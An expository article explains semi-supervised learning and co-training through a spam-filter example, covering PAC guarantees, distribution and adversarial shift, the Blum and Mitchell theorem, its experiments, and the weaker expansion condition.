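# Co-training and semi-supervised learning when an adversary shapes the data

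## Learning from few labels, and who supplies the rest of the data

Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier from a few examples with known answers, called labels, and many without. Its main appeal is that it saves money on labeling. Somebody has to read a message or study an X-ray to label it, while unlabeled messages and X-rays accumulate anyway. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) gives 1 to 10% as a typical share of labeled examples. The best-understood method is co-training, in which two classifiers use different parts of each example and supply labels to each other. A 1998 theorem gives conditions under which co-training must succeed.

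Those conditions concern data that nobody has tampered with. But the unlabeled set is usually large because it was collected from an open place such as an inbox or the web, and anyone who can write to that place can add to the training data. How much of the theory still holds then depends on what it guarantees and what the attacker can do.

### Classifiers, errors and a mailbox

A classifier is a rule h that takes a description x of an example and returns a label y. *Understanding Machine Learning*, the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, takes spam filtering as its first machine-learning task and begins with a filter that memorises every message the user has marked as spam. This filter has no basis for judging a message it has never received, even one that differs from known spam by a single word, so learning requires generalising from the marked messages to new ones.

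The running example uses the same task, with invented round numbers. A filter receives 1,000 messages, 500 of them spam and 500 legitimate. Each message is described in two separate parts, called views. One view is the text, and the other is the sending server and the link targets. The user has marked a few messages as spam or legitimate, and these are the labelled examples. The rest are unlabelled examples, for which the filter has both views but no label.

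The error rate of a filter is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a fresh message from the same source. A filter that lets everything through has an error rate of 50% here, since half the messages are spam and it mislabels all of them. A filter with an error rate of 5% mislabels about 50 messages in 1,000. The error rate depends on the mailbox as well as the filter, so the same filter may have a quite different error rate on another mailbox.

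### What a guarantee looks like

The usual standard for a guarantee in this field goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and bears the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the modern definition. Let D be the unknown probability distribution from which examples come, and f the true labelling rule, which belongs to some known class of rules. The error of a classifier h is

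error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

An algorithm PAC-learns the class if, for every D, every f in the class and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it needs only a finite number of independent labelled examples to have probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a classifier with error at most ε. The definition also bounds running time, because Valiant wanted learning that a real machine could carry out.

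Both parameters are necessary. No finite sample covers every rare kind of message, so some error ε has to remain. The parameter δ accounts for the risk of an unlucky sample. If the user marks ten messages at random from the half-spam mailbox, there is about one chance in a thousand that all ten are legitimate, and then no method could learn from them what spam looks like. Valiant's original version was narrower. It used one parameter for both bounds, and its learned rules could miss positive cases but never accept a negative one.

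The number of labels an algorithm needs depends on how many candidate rules it must choose among. Suppose it has a list of N candidates, including the true rule, and picks any that fits all m labelled messages. A rule with error above ε fits m independent messages with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most N such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the messages is at most N·e^(−εm), which drops to δ once m reaches ln(N/δ)/ε. With a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that comes to 369 labelled messages, more than a third of the mailbox. When unlabelled data help, they do so largely by shortening the list. If they eliminated all but 100 candidates without losing the true rule, 185 labelled messages would be enough.

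The guarantee holds for any distribution D, but only if the training examples are drawn independently from D and the classifier is then applied to the same D. Servedio compares a classifier used on a different distribution to an animal that learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and is now in a rain forest.

### Why unlabelled data need an assumption

Any joint distribution of descriptions and labels splits into two factors:

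P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

The first factor is how often each kind of message turns up, and the second is how likely a message of that kind is to be spam. Unlabelled messages are a sample from the first factor, P(x), alone. Suppose they fall into two clear groups, 500 about invoices and 500 about family news. The filter can find these groups without any labels, but it can't determine which group is spam, or whether the groups separate spam from legitimate mail at all, since half of each group might be spam.

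*Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) surveys the formal versions of this point. In a model due to Seeger, one parameter μ governs P(x), another parameter θ governs P(y | x), and nature draws the two independently. When Bayes' rule is used to compute the posterior probability of θ, the unlabelled messages appear only in a factor that depends only on μ and cancels out, so no number of them changes the belief about θ. Golovnev and colleagues reached a similar result without any probabilities over rules. If the set of possible messages is finite and every way of labelling it is allowed, semi-supervised learning has no advantage over any ordinary method that fits its labelled examples, provided the ordinary method may have twice the ε and δ.

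So some assumption has to link the two factors, P(x) and P(y | x). A common one is the cluster assumption, that examples in the same dense group tend to share a label, so the boundary between classes should run through sparse regions. Co-training relies on the multi-view assumption, that the description of an example splits into two parts, each sufficient to determine the label. The direction of cause and effect also matters. Mey and Loog report an argument by Schölkopf and colleagues that P(x) is uninformative about P(y | x) when the features cause the label, but can be informative when the label causes the features, as an illness causes its symptoms. Spam seems to fit the second case, since a sender decides to send spam before composing it.

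Unlabelled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed when its distribution is related to the labels in the right way. In a construction by Niyogi, all examples lie on an unknown closed curve in the plane, with one stretch of the curve in one class and the rest in the other. Once unlabelled points have revealed the curve, the learner only has to find the two points where the class changes. Without unlabelled data, no finite number of labels gives a PAC guarantee across all such curves.

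Knowing P(x) alone can sometimes help, because the error rate is an average over messages and so depends on P(x) even when P(y | x) does not. If every filter the designer can build must make some errors, knowing which messages are common helps the designer choose one that errs mostly on rare ones. Mey and Loog describe a reweighting method by Sokolovska and colleagues that gains accuracy this way, but only when the model is wrong, and such gains are modest compared with those from a true assumption.

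A semi-supervised classifier that relies on a false assumption can do worse than one that ignores the unlabelled data. Krijthe and Loog proved that, for a broad family of classifiers, there is always some possible labelling of the unlabelled examples for which the semi-supervised classifier does worse on them than the purely supervised one. That labelling may be an unlikely worst case in a mailbox no adversary has touched, but it is more likely if an opponent writes the messages.

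### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data (the source) and that of the data the classifier is used on (the target). The theory of shift tries to bound a classifier's error on the target by its error on the source plus some measure of how far apart the two distributions are. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) has the same aim. Shifts are usually classified by which factor of the joint distribution has changed, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets out.

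In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Contrast and brightness change, but an image of a pedestrian keeps the same label.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives a medical example in which prevention lowers the infection rate, but patients with a given diagnosis present as before. Suppose 10% of patients are infected, and fever occurs in 90% of the infected and 10% of the others. Then half of the feverish patients are infected. If prevention cuts the infection rate to 2%, only about 16% of feverish patients are infected, and a classifier that still gives them a 50% chance of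 infection overstates the risk about threefold.

Concept shift changes P(y | x) but leaves P(x) alone. For example, if a user unsubscribes from a shop's newsletter and it keeps coming, mail that was legitimate last month is now spam. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), concept shift can occur when classes are relative to a frame of reference. A user's idea of unwanted mail is surely relative in this way. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal this shift, because the messages look the same as before.

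Writers use these terms somewhat differently (some also count the arrival of a new class as label shift), and real changes often combine more than one kind.

In semi-supervised learning, a shift can also occur between the labelled and unlabelled parts of the training data. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in *C-Score* that most methods based on pseudo-labels, a model's own guesses reused as training labels, assume that both parts share a distribution, and that data collected in open settings may violate this assumption. The standard experiment tends to hide the problem. As Ouali and colleagues describe it, researchers take a fully labelled dataset and discard most of the labels. The two parts therefore match by construction, which is not guaranteed for the mail in an inbox.

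### When someone chooses the change

Adversarial shift is distribution shift chosen by someone who wants the classifier to err. Suppose a filter with a 2% error rate misjudges about 20 of 1,000 messages, and ten of those are spam that it let through. Ordinary drift in people's writing habits might raise the error rate to 3%. But a spammer who finds one of the ten can send it a thousand times, and on that traffic the same filter has an error rate of 100%. The correct label of every message is unchanged, so this is formally only covariate shift, but the spammer has moved all the probability onto the filter's mistakes. A low error rate on the source distribution therefore doesn't limit the damage unless something also limits how far the distribution can move.

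Spammers can also change P(y | x). If they copy legitimate mail so closely that some spam and legitimate messages have the same description, the probability that a message with that description is spam changes. A theory that assigns each description exactly one correct label cannot represent this case, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* gives each description a probability distribution over labels.

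"Robust to an adversary" has no definite meaning until we specify the adversary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four questions cover most of what matters for the guarantees discussed here.

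An adversary may be able to alter the labelled examples, the unlabelled ones, the test inputs that the classifier receives in use, or some combination. Altering training data is poisoning, and altering test inputs is evasion. A backdoor attack needs both, because the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data and presents it again in a test input. Spam filters were an early target, and Vassilev and colleagues date poisoning attacks on them to 2008. Spammers routinely write test inputs, and if the filter trains on recent mail, they have also written part of the unlabelled set. Labels are harder to alter, although someone who opens accounts and presses the "not spam" button can influence some of them.

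*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced an attack that requires control of just 0.1% of the unlabelled data. In the mailbox, that would be one message. If one gang sends all the spam, it controls 500 messages.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Researchers study this case because it is the worst one. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, except perhaps its answers to queries. Most spammers are probably in between, in what Vassilev and colleagues call the gray-box range, because they don't have the filter's training data but do have plenty of similar mail in their own inboxes.

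An adversary may be able to react to the classifier. For example, a spammer with an account at the same provider can send a message, check whether it arrived, reword it and try again. The PAC guarantee holds for every distribution D, including one picked by an adversary, as long as the adversary picks D before training and both the training sample and the later messages are then drawn from it at random. If the adversary chooses messages after seeing what the filter does, we can no longer assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and the bound of ε doesn't apply to those messages.

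## The co-training guarantee and its two premises

A web page can be described by its own text and by the text of the links that point to it. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to use both to sort university web pages with very few labels. The phrase "research interests" on a page is weak evidence that it is a faculty home page, and so is the phrase "my advisor" in a link to it. A program can collect all the pages that have "my advisor" in an incoming link, treat them as probable faculty pages, and use their text to train a classifier that ignores links. That classifier can then label pages to train a second classifier that uses only the link text.

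Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2006), in *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, credit Blum and Mitchell with the first formal account of learning from several views, but note that the idea had already appeared in work on word senses and on speech recognition. Blum and Mitchell added a theorem that gives a reason to expect it to work, under two premises. The first, redundancy, is that each view determines the correct label by itself. The second, conditional independence, is that once the label is known, one view carries no further information about the other.

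### Redundancy and compatibility

Let X1 be the set of possible values of one view (in the mailbox, the message texts) and X2 the set of possible values of the other (the sending servers and link targets). An example is a pair (x1, x2) drawn from a distribution D. The learner chooses a rule for texts from a class C1 and a rule for servers from a class C2. Redundancy requires that there be a target function f1 in C1 and a target function f2 in C2 such that every example D can produce has the label

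f1(x1) = f2(x2).

A filter that read only the text could then be perfect, given enough labels, and so could a filter that saw only the server.

This has a consequence that the learner can check without labels. If a text rule and a server rule disagree about some message in the mailbox, they cannot both be right, so the learner can discard the pair. Blum and Mitchell call a pair of functions compatible with D when the probability of such a disagreement is zero. More generally, they define the degree of compatibility as

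1 − Pr[f1(x1) ≠ f2(x2)].

A pair that disagrees on 30 of every 1,000 messages has a degree of 0.97. The theory assumes that the true pair has a degree of exactly 1, so unlabelled messages shorten the list of candidate rules.

One view can sometimes supply labels for the other directly. Suppose a message counts as spam only if its text has all of several features, and the designer knows that one of them is a web link. Any message without a link is then legitimate, so its server becomes a correctly labelled example for the server filter, even though the user never marked the message.

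Blum and Mitchell place their setting between two older kinds of model, one in which the distribution is neutral and one in which a helpful teacher picks the examples. Co-training assumes that unlabelled data are somewhat helpful, and the theorem depends on how helpful they are.

### A graph of texts and servers

Blum and Mitchell represent D as a bipartite graph, with each possible text as a node on the left and each possible server as a node on the right. An edge joins a text to a server if that combination has non-zero probability, and the probability is the edge's weight. A compatible pair of rules labels the nodes so that no edge joins a spam node to a legitimate one. All the messages in a connected component must therefore share a label.

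Suppose four messages arrive: text A from server 1, text B from server 1, text B from server 2, and text C from server 3. The first three form one component. If the user marks the message with text A as spam, then server 1 is a spam server, so text B is spam, so server 2 is also a spam server. That one label determines the labels of all three messages and of any later message with text A from server 2, but text C remains undecided.

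The chain of inference is reliable only if the premise holds. If server 2 belongs to a large mail provider used by both spammers and ordinary people, the server does not determine the label, and the inference labels all of those customers' mail as spam.

### Counting labels with a rote learner

Blum and Mitchell show how much the graph can reduce the need for labelled examples by considering a learner that does not generalise at all. It labels a message only when the labelled examples and compatibility determine its label, and otherwise abstains.

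If there are N equally likely texts, a rote learner that sees only texts has to abstain whenever a text is new to it. After m labelled messages, the chance that it abstains on the next one is (1 − 1/N)^m, so the number of labels needed to reach a given abstention rate grows roughly in proportion to N. With 1,000 texts, it takes about 3,000 labels to reduce the abstention rate to 5%.

Now give the learner both views, and enough unlabelled messages that every possible combination of text and server has already appeared. One label is then enough for a whole component. If the components have probabilities P1, …, Pk, the chance that the learner abstains on the next message after m labels is

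P1(1 − P1)^m + … + Pk(1 − Pk)^m.

Each term is the probability that the new message falls in a given component while none of the m labelled messages did. Whatever the value of Pj, its term is at most 1/(em), where e is about 2.718. The sum is therefore at most k/(em), which drops to ε once m reaches k/(eε). This label count is of order k/ε, as Blum and Mitchell state, and does not depend on the number of texts. Ten components and an ε of 0.05 require at most 74 labels. With only two components of equal probability, the sum is (1/2)^m, and five labels are enough for the same ε.

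The learner sees only the combinations in its unlabelled sample, so a component of the true graph may at first appear as several fragments, each needing its own label. The fragments merge as messages accumulate. How fast they merge depends on the component's minimum cut, the smallest total probability of edges whose removal would split it. Using Karger's result on random graphs, Blum and Mitchell show that on the order of (log N)/λ unlabelled messages are enough, where λ is the smallest minimum cut of any component in the graph. Suppose half of 1,000 texts and half of 1,000 servers are spam, and every combination within a class is equally likely. There are 500,000 possible combinations, but about 7,000 messages (N ln N, with N = 1,000) are roughly enough to join each class into one piece. If two parts of a component are connected only by combinations that occur once in 100,000 messages, the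 learner will need either on the order of 100,000 messages to find the connection or one more label.

### Two views of the word "plant"

An older program shows both how useful such components are and how strict the premise is. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky (1995) wanted to determine whether each occurrence of the word "plant" meant a living thing or a factory. He had 7,538 unlabeled occurrences. He picked two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", and tagged every occurrence that had one of them nearby. This tagged 82 occurrences as living things and 106 as factories, and left 98% untagged.

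His program then learned which other nearby words, such as "animal" or "equipment", went with each sense. It tagged the occurrences it could classify with high probability and retrained on the larger set. Writers rarely use a word in two senses within one document, so if several occurrences in an article were already tagged as living plants, the program could also extend that tag to the rest. It could then learn new clue words, such as "cell", that had never appeared near an old one. Its accuracy in tests exceeded 96%.

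Blum and Mitchell treat word-sense disambiguation as a case where each occurrence of a word has two views, the document it is in and the words around it. In the graph, documents are nodes on the left and local contexts are nodes on the right. Each occurrence is an edge between its document and its context, and all the occurrences in a connected component must have the same sense.

Yarowsky checked the assumption about documents on 37,232 hand-tagged examples of ten ambiguous words. When a word occurred more than once in a document, it had the document's majority sense 99.8% of the time. The assumption was therefore excellent evidence, but he still made the constraint optional and let strong local evidence override it. A strict rote learner applies the constraint without exception, so even rare violations can cause many errors. A single document that used "plant" in both senses could connect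 the living component to the factory component, and the learner would then give every occurrence in the merged component the same label.

### Two copies of one view

Redundancy alone is not enough. If the second view is a copy of the message's text, it determines the label whenever the text does, so the premise holds perfectly. But every rule for texts has an identical partner that agrees with it on every message, so all rules are compatible and the list of candidates is as long as before. In the graph, each text is connected only to its own copy, which gives N components, so the rote learner again needs a number of labels proportional to N. Blum and Mitchell mention this case, x1 = x2, as an example of an unhelpful distribution.

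A 2009 blog post, *The redundancy of view-redundancy for co-training*, describes the result of running co-training on the two copies anyway. One classifier labels messages from their text, and a second learns from those labels using the same text. This is self-training, in which a classifier trains on its own labels. The second classifier inherits the first's mistakes, and nothing in the data contradicts them. Self-training can work, but only under some other assumption. Co-training adds something only if the views differ enough that the messages one classifier gets wrong are ordinary examples in the other's view.

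### Conditional independence

Blum and Mitchell secure that difference with a strong condition. Once the label y is fixed, the two views must be statistically independent:

Pr[x1, x2 | y] = Pr[x1 | y] · Pr[x2 | y].

Among spam messages, then, the text doesn't help predict which server sent the message, and the same is true among legitimate messages. The views are still related across the whole mailbox, because a message with spam text is more likely to come from a spam server.

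A question in *Paper 3 Quiz* (2008), set for a university course, shows that two views can be independent overall without being conditionally independent given the label. Each view takes the value 0, 1 or 2, and all nine combinations are equally likely, so the views are independent. The label is positive when exactly one view equals 1. Each view therefore equals 1 in half of the positive examples. Conditional independence would require both to equal 1 in a quarter of those examples, but the labeling rule excludes that combination. Redundancy also fails, because a value of 0 in one view does not determine the label.

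Blum and Mitchell consider conditional independence a reasonable starting assumption for web pages because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But they add that their own theorem can be read as showing why the assumption is "not really so plausible after all", and a footnote explains why in terms of the graph. Under conditional independence, the probability that a spam message contains a given text and comes from a given server is the product of the two separate probabilities. This product is positive whenever the text and the server both occur in spam, so every spam text is joined to every spam server. The same holds for legitimate messages, so the graph has just two components. Only four pairs of rules are compatible with this graph: the true pair, the true pair with its labels swapped, and the two pairs that give every message the same label.

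So anyone who knows D and knows that both kinds of mail exist can already separate the two classes, but can't tell which is which. Blum and Mitchell had criticised an older approach on similar grounds. That approach assumes that each class follows a Gaussian distribution. The unlabelled data then leave only two candidates, the best linear boundary and its reverse, so it is no surprise that unlabelled data help. Compatibility was meant to allow weaker assumptions about the distribution, but adding conditional independence removes much of that generality.

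Spam can easily violate conditional independence. Suppose it consists of two campaigns of equal size, one advertising pills only from server A and the other sending false invoices only from server B. Under conditional independence, a quarter of the spam would be pill advertisements from server B, but there are none. Suppose also that a text classifier that recognises only pill advertisements labels the mail used to train a server classifier. It flags half of the spam and no legitimate mail. The server classifier then learns that all mail from A is spam and all mail from B is legitimate, so every false invoice gets through. More messages don't correct this, because all the missed spam comes from server B instead of being spread across both servers. Spam is particularly prone to this problem because the same sender writes the text and chooses the server.

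### A weak rule as a source of noisy labels

When the condition does hold, a very poor rule is enough to start from. Blum and Mitchell call a rule h a weakly useful predictor of f if, for some γ that is not negligibly small,

Pr[h(x) = 1] ≥ γ and

Pr[f(x) = 1 | h(x) = 1] ≥ Pr[f(x) = 1] + γ.

The rule must apply to a reasonable share of examples, and the positive label must be noticeably more probable among those examples than in general. ("Not negligibly small" means that 1/γ grows at most polynomially in the length of the descriptions.) The paper's example for course home pages is the word "handouts". Many course pages don't contain it and some other pages do, but a page that contains it is more likely than average to be a course page.

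Suppose h flags every text in the mailbox that contains a certain suspicious phrase. It flags 200 of the 1,000 messages, of which 160 are spam and 40 are legitimate. The mailbox contains 500 spam messages in total, so the base rate of spam is p = 0.5. The flagged share is c = 0.2, and the share of spam among flagged messages is q = 0.8. This rule is a poor spam filter because it misses 340 spam messages and has an error rate of 38%.

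Theorem 1 assumes that the two views are conditionally independent given the label, and that some algorithm can PAC-learn C2 even when each training label is wrong with some fixed probability below one half. Under these assumptions, a learner given a weakly useful predictor h that uses only x1 can reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled data alone. The few labelled examples are needed only to find h.

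The proof treats the output of h as a label for the other view. For each message, the learner sets the text aside, keeps the server, and records whether h flagged the text. The result is a training set for the server filter, with many wrong labels. Two numbers describe how wrong they are. The miss rate α is the probability that h fails to flag a spam message, and the false-alarm rate β is the probability that it flags a legitimate one. By Bayes' rule,

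Pr[h(x1) = 1 | f(x) = 1] = qc/p, so α = 1 − qc/p, and

Pr[h(x1) = 1 | f(x) = 0] = (1 − q)c/(1 − p) = β.

For the suspicious phrase, α is 1 − 0.16/0.5 = 0.68, and β is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08. They add up to 0.76. In general,

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

Since h is weakly useful, both c and q − p are at least γ. The product p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, so the sum is at most 1 − 4γ², which is below 1.

The argument depends on conditional independence at one step. Among spam messages, the text is independent of the server, and therefore so is whether h flags the message. So h will flag about 32% of the messages from any server that sends only spam, and about 8% of those from any legitimate server. Its errors are frequent but spread evenly across the servers of each type, so the difference between the two rates is clear with enough mail. In the example with two campaigns, α was 0.5 and β was 0, a smaller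 total than here, but the method still failed because h flagged every message from one spam server and none from the other.

The size of the gap, 1 − α − β, determines how much mail the learner needs. By a rough normal approximation, about 25 messages from one server are enough to tell a 32% rate from an 8% rate with a 5% chance of error either way. A much weaker phrase might occur in 2% of messages and raise the probability of spam only from 50% to 55%. It would appear in 2.2% of spam and 1.8% of legitimate mail. The theorem covers this phrase too, but the same test would take about 13,000 messages.

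### From noisy labels to an accurate rule

Most servers send too few messages to count flags server by server, so the filter has to generalise across servers. This is why the theorem requires a learning algorithm that tolerates noise. Such algorithms usually assume that positive and negative labels are wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half. Here the rates are 68% and 8%, so they are unequal and the first is well above one half.

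Choosing the rule that best fits the flags would be a mistake, because a useless rule can fit them better than the correct one. The correct server rule disagrees with the flags on 380 of the 1,000 messages (the 340 missed and the 40 falsely flagged), while a rule that calls every server legitimate disagrees with them on only 200.

Blum and Mitchell solve this by adding more noise. The learner flags a random 37.5% of the messages that h did not flag. That lowers the miss rate to 0.68 × 0.625 = 0.425 and raises the false-alarm rate to 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.375 = 0.425. Both error rates are now 42.5%, so the standard algorithm applies. The same adjustment works whenever α + β is below 1, and the equalised rate is then below one half.

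In practice, the learner doesn't know α and β, so it doesn't know how many labels to flip. It can try every possible number of flips, train a rule for each, and compare the rules on further messages. Those messages also have only noisy labels, so the comparison must not simply count disagreements with them. A better score, where lower is better, adds the share of unflagged messages that the rule classifies as spam to the share of flagged messages that it classifies as legitimate. The rule that lets everything through scores 0 + 1 = 1, and the correct rule scores 340/800 + 40/200 = 0.625.

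Blum and Mitchell note that many kinds of rule can be learned under this sort of noise, including all those learnable in the statistical query model, where the learner uses only estimated frequencies and never single examples. The theorem also concerns computing time. Finding the pair of half-spaces (rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold) that agrees best on unlabelled data is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known or expected. The noisy-label argument avoids that search under conditional independence.

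*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) extends this result to a strong model that learns from labels supplied by a weaker one. Its bounds reduce exactly to those of Blum and Mitchell when the weak labels depend only on x1, the strong model sees only x2, and the two views are conditionally independent given the true label. The general version also allows dependent views.

### How much redundancy the proof needs

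The proof relies on conditional independence at its central step and barely uses redundancy. *The redundancy of view-redundancy for co-training* argues that redundancy is unnecessary. If the views are conditionally independent, then within each class the text classifier's errors are spread across the servers in proportion to the mail each one sends. This holds whether or not a perfect text rule exists, so the server classifier can average the errors out.

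The post answers two objections. Without redundancy neither classifier is good enough alone, so which of them should handle new mail? Both, because conditional independence makes their evidence easy to combine. Suppose that the text of a message gives an 80% probability of spam, that the server also gives 80%, and that half of all mail is spam. Multiplying the odds, 4 to 1 and 4 to 1, gives 16 to 1, or about 94%. (If the classes are unequal, the base rate has to be divided out once, or it counts twice.)

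The other objection is that co-training usually passes on only the examples a classifier labels with high confidence, and without redundancy there may be none. The post's answer is to pass on every example with its score. This only requires the average score to differ between spam and legitimate mail, which is true of nearly any useful classifier.

We can use the noise calculation to estimate how much disagreement is tolerable. Suppose the best text rule and the best server rule disagree on 10% of messages, 5% in each direction, and the views are otherwise unrelated. If we use the flags from the suspicious phrase as labels for the server rule, the miss rate rises from 0.68 to 0.704 and the false-alarm rate from 0.08 to 0.104. Their sum rises from 0.76 to 0.808, still well below 1. Imperfect redundancy makes the labels noisier, so the learner needs more mail, but the method doesn't fail as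 the rote learner does.

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives a similar formal result that keeps conditional independence but replaces the assumption that a view determines the label with a weaker one, mutual irreducibility. For spam, this means that the distribution of servers sending spam is not a mixture of the distribution for legitimate mail and some other distribution, nor is the reverse true. Under these conditions, there is an algorithm whose error approaches the lowest achievable as the data grow. That limit need not be zero, so the guarantee is weaker than in the 1998 theorem, where the error falls below any chosen ε.

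Redundancy without independence is not enough. Two copies of the same text satisfy redundancy perfectly, but co-training gains nothing from them. The guarantee therefore depends more on independence, which Blum and Mitchell themselves found hard to believe, than on redundancy.

### The algorithm and the web pages

The algorithm that made co-training popular differs from the procedure in the proof. It begins with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one, from which it draws a pool of 75 examples at random. It then repeats these steps 30 times:

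1. Train one classifier on the labelled set using only the first view, and another using only the second.
2. Let each classifier pick from the pool the one example it most confidently labels positive and the three it most confidently labels negative.
3. Add these examples to the labelled set, with the labels the classifiers gave them.
4. Refill the pool with eight random examples from the unlabelled set.

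Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 web pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. The task was to recognise course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. One view was the words on the page and the other was the words in links to it. Both classifiers used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats words as independent clues. In each of five runs, Blum and Mitchell set aside 263 random pages for testing, kept the labels of 3 course pages and 9 other pages, and used the rest as unlabelled data. They also tested a combined classifier, which multiplies the probabilities from the two views. The error rates, averaged over the five runs, were as follows.

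| Classifier | Trained on 12 labels only | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

A classifier that never predicts a course page would have an error rate of 22%. Co-training cut the combined classifier's mistakes from about 29 to 13 per 263 test pages. That is a large gain from twelve labels, but the evidence is narrow. The five runs draw on the same 1,051 pages, and Blum and Mitchell stress that they had only one dataset and one target. The algorithm also benefited from adding one positive example for every three negative ones, a ratio chosen because it roughly matched the true proportion of course pages. A user with only twelve labels might not know that proportion.

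The experiment also does not test Theorem 1, which covers a single round of teaching in which one weak rule labels everything and a classifier on the other view learns from those labels. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004) note in *Co-Training and Expansion* that the 1998 guarantee is "one-shot" in this sense. Under conditional independence, one round is enough to reach any desired accuracy, given enough unlabelled data. The algorithm in the experiment instead runs for 30 rounds and selects examples by confidence. It also puts all the new labels into one shared set, so each classifier trains partly on examples that it labelled itself, as in self-training. Balcan and colleagues explain why repetition helps by using expansion, a weaker condition than conditional independence.

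A variant called co-EM stays closer to the proof, and Muslea and colleagues call it the closest implementation of the 1998 theory. Each classifier in turn assigns a probability to every unlabelled example, not just the few it is most confident about, and the other classifier trains on all of them. Co-EM may also work better in practice, since *Co-EM Support Vector Learning* (2004) found that it outperformed co-training on many problems. A version built on support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, gave the most accurate results reported up to then for recognising course web pages.

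### Checking the premises in real data

In *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, Du, Ling and Zhou (2010) used the fully labelled collection of course pages to measure how closely the two premises held. To test redundancy, they trained classifiers on each view and on both together. The least accurate fell 0.12 short of perfect accuracy. To test independence, they took the pages of one class at a time and tried to predict each feature of one view from the whole of the other view. The predictions were at most 0.15 more accurate than always guessing the feature's more common value.

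Neither premise holds exactly, but Du and colleagues consider both numbers small enough to explain why co-training works on this collection. The 0.12 figure may also explain the middle row of the table. If the link text is the weaker view, as seems likely, even a link classifier trained on every label has an error rate of about 12%, so the co-trained one, at 11.6%, had little room to improve.

The independence figure can miss strong dependence when words are rare. If a word occurs on 1% of pages, always guessing that it is absent is right 99% of the time, and no predictor can improve on that accuracy by more than 0.01. A rare word could therefore be tied perfectly to a particular link and barely affect the measure. In a mailbox, the measure would miss a small spam campaign with its own wording and server for the same reason.

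Du and colleagues also ran co-training on 30 standard datasets that had no natural views, randomly splitting each dataset's features in half 20 times. Co-training beat training on the labelled examples alone in 137 of the 600 splits. It won every time the redundancy shortfall was below 0.08 and the independence measure below 0.22, but all of those splits came from two datasets. (The course pages, with a shortfall of 0.12, would fall just outside this region.) In one of the two datasets, every feature on its own classified with more than 79% accuracy, so any half of them made a good view. On a third dataset, most single features were only about 55% accurate, and co-training lost in all 20 splits. Counted by dataset, co-training had 5 wins, 17 ties and 8 losses, so without some reason to believe in the views, it was more likely to do harm than good.

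All these measurements used full or large sets of labels, which someone who needs co-training does not have. Du and colleagues found that they could not reliably verify either premise with small labelled sets. Twelve labels are too few to test redundancy, because a classifier with a 12% error rate has about a 22% chance of getting twelve randomly chosen pages all right, so an insufficient view can easily look perfect. Independence is even harder to test, because it requires estimating how words and links occur together within each class, and one class has only three of the twelve labelled pages. The user therefore has to assume the premises hold, based largely on knowledge of how the data came about, such as the fact that different people write pages and links.

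## When the views are not independent: expansion

Conditional independence often fails, but later theorists found that co-training still works under a weaker condition. It needs only a fairly small number of links between the messages the filter can already classify and those it can't, as long as the two classifiers teach each other for many rounds and are almost never confidently wrong.

### Weak dependence

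Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, took the first step by replacing conditional independence with weak dependence. Balcan and colleagues state the condition as follows. There must be some α above zero such that, for every set S1 of spam texts and every set S2 of spam servers,

Pr[S2 | S1] ≥ α · Pr[S2],

where all probabilities are over spam only. Conditional independence makes Pr[S2 | S1] equal to Pr[S2], so α is 1. If α is 0.2, a server that sends 10% of all spam must send at least 2% of the spam with any given text.

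One round of teaching is still enough under this seemingly much milder condition. Suppose the filter recognises only a few rare spam texts, and trains a server classifier on the messages that contain them until the classifier misses just 1% of those messages. Let M be the set of spam servers it misses. Weak dependence implies that α · Pr[M] is at most 0.01, so with α = 0.2 these servers send at most 5% of all spam, and the classifier catches at least 95%.

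Weak dependence has such a strong consequence that it must exclude a lot of data. In the earlier example of two spam campaigns, server B never sends a pill advertisement, so α is zero. More generally, weak dependence fails whenever a large group of texts never occurs with a large group of servers, which seems likely in any mailbox with several independent spammers.

### Expansion

Balcan, Blum and Yang's alternative only requires the filter's knowledge to grow a little in each round. Let S1 be the set of texts that the text classifier confidently labels as spam, and S2 the set of servers that the server classifier confidently labels as spam. The distribution of spam is ε-expanding if, for every such pair of sets,

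Pr[exactly one of S1 and S2] ≥ ε · min(Pr[both], Pr[neither]).

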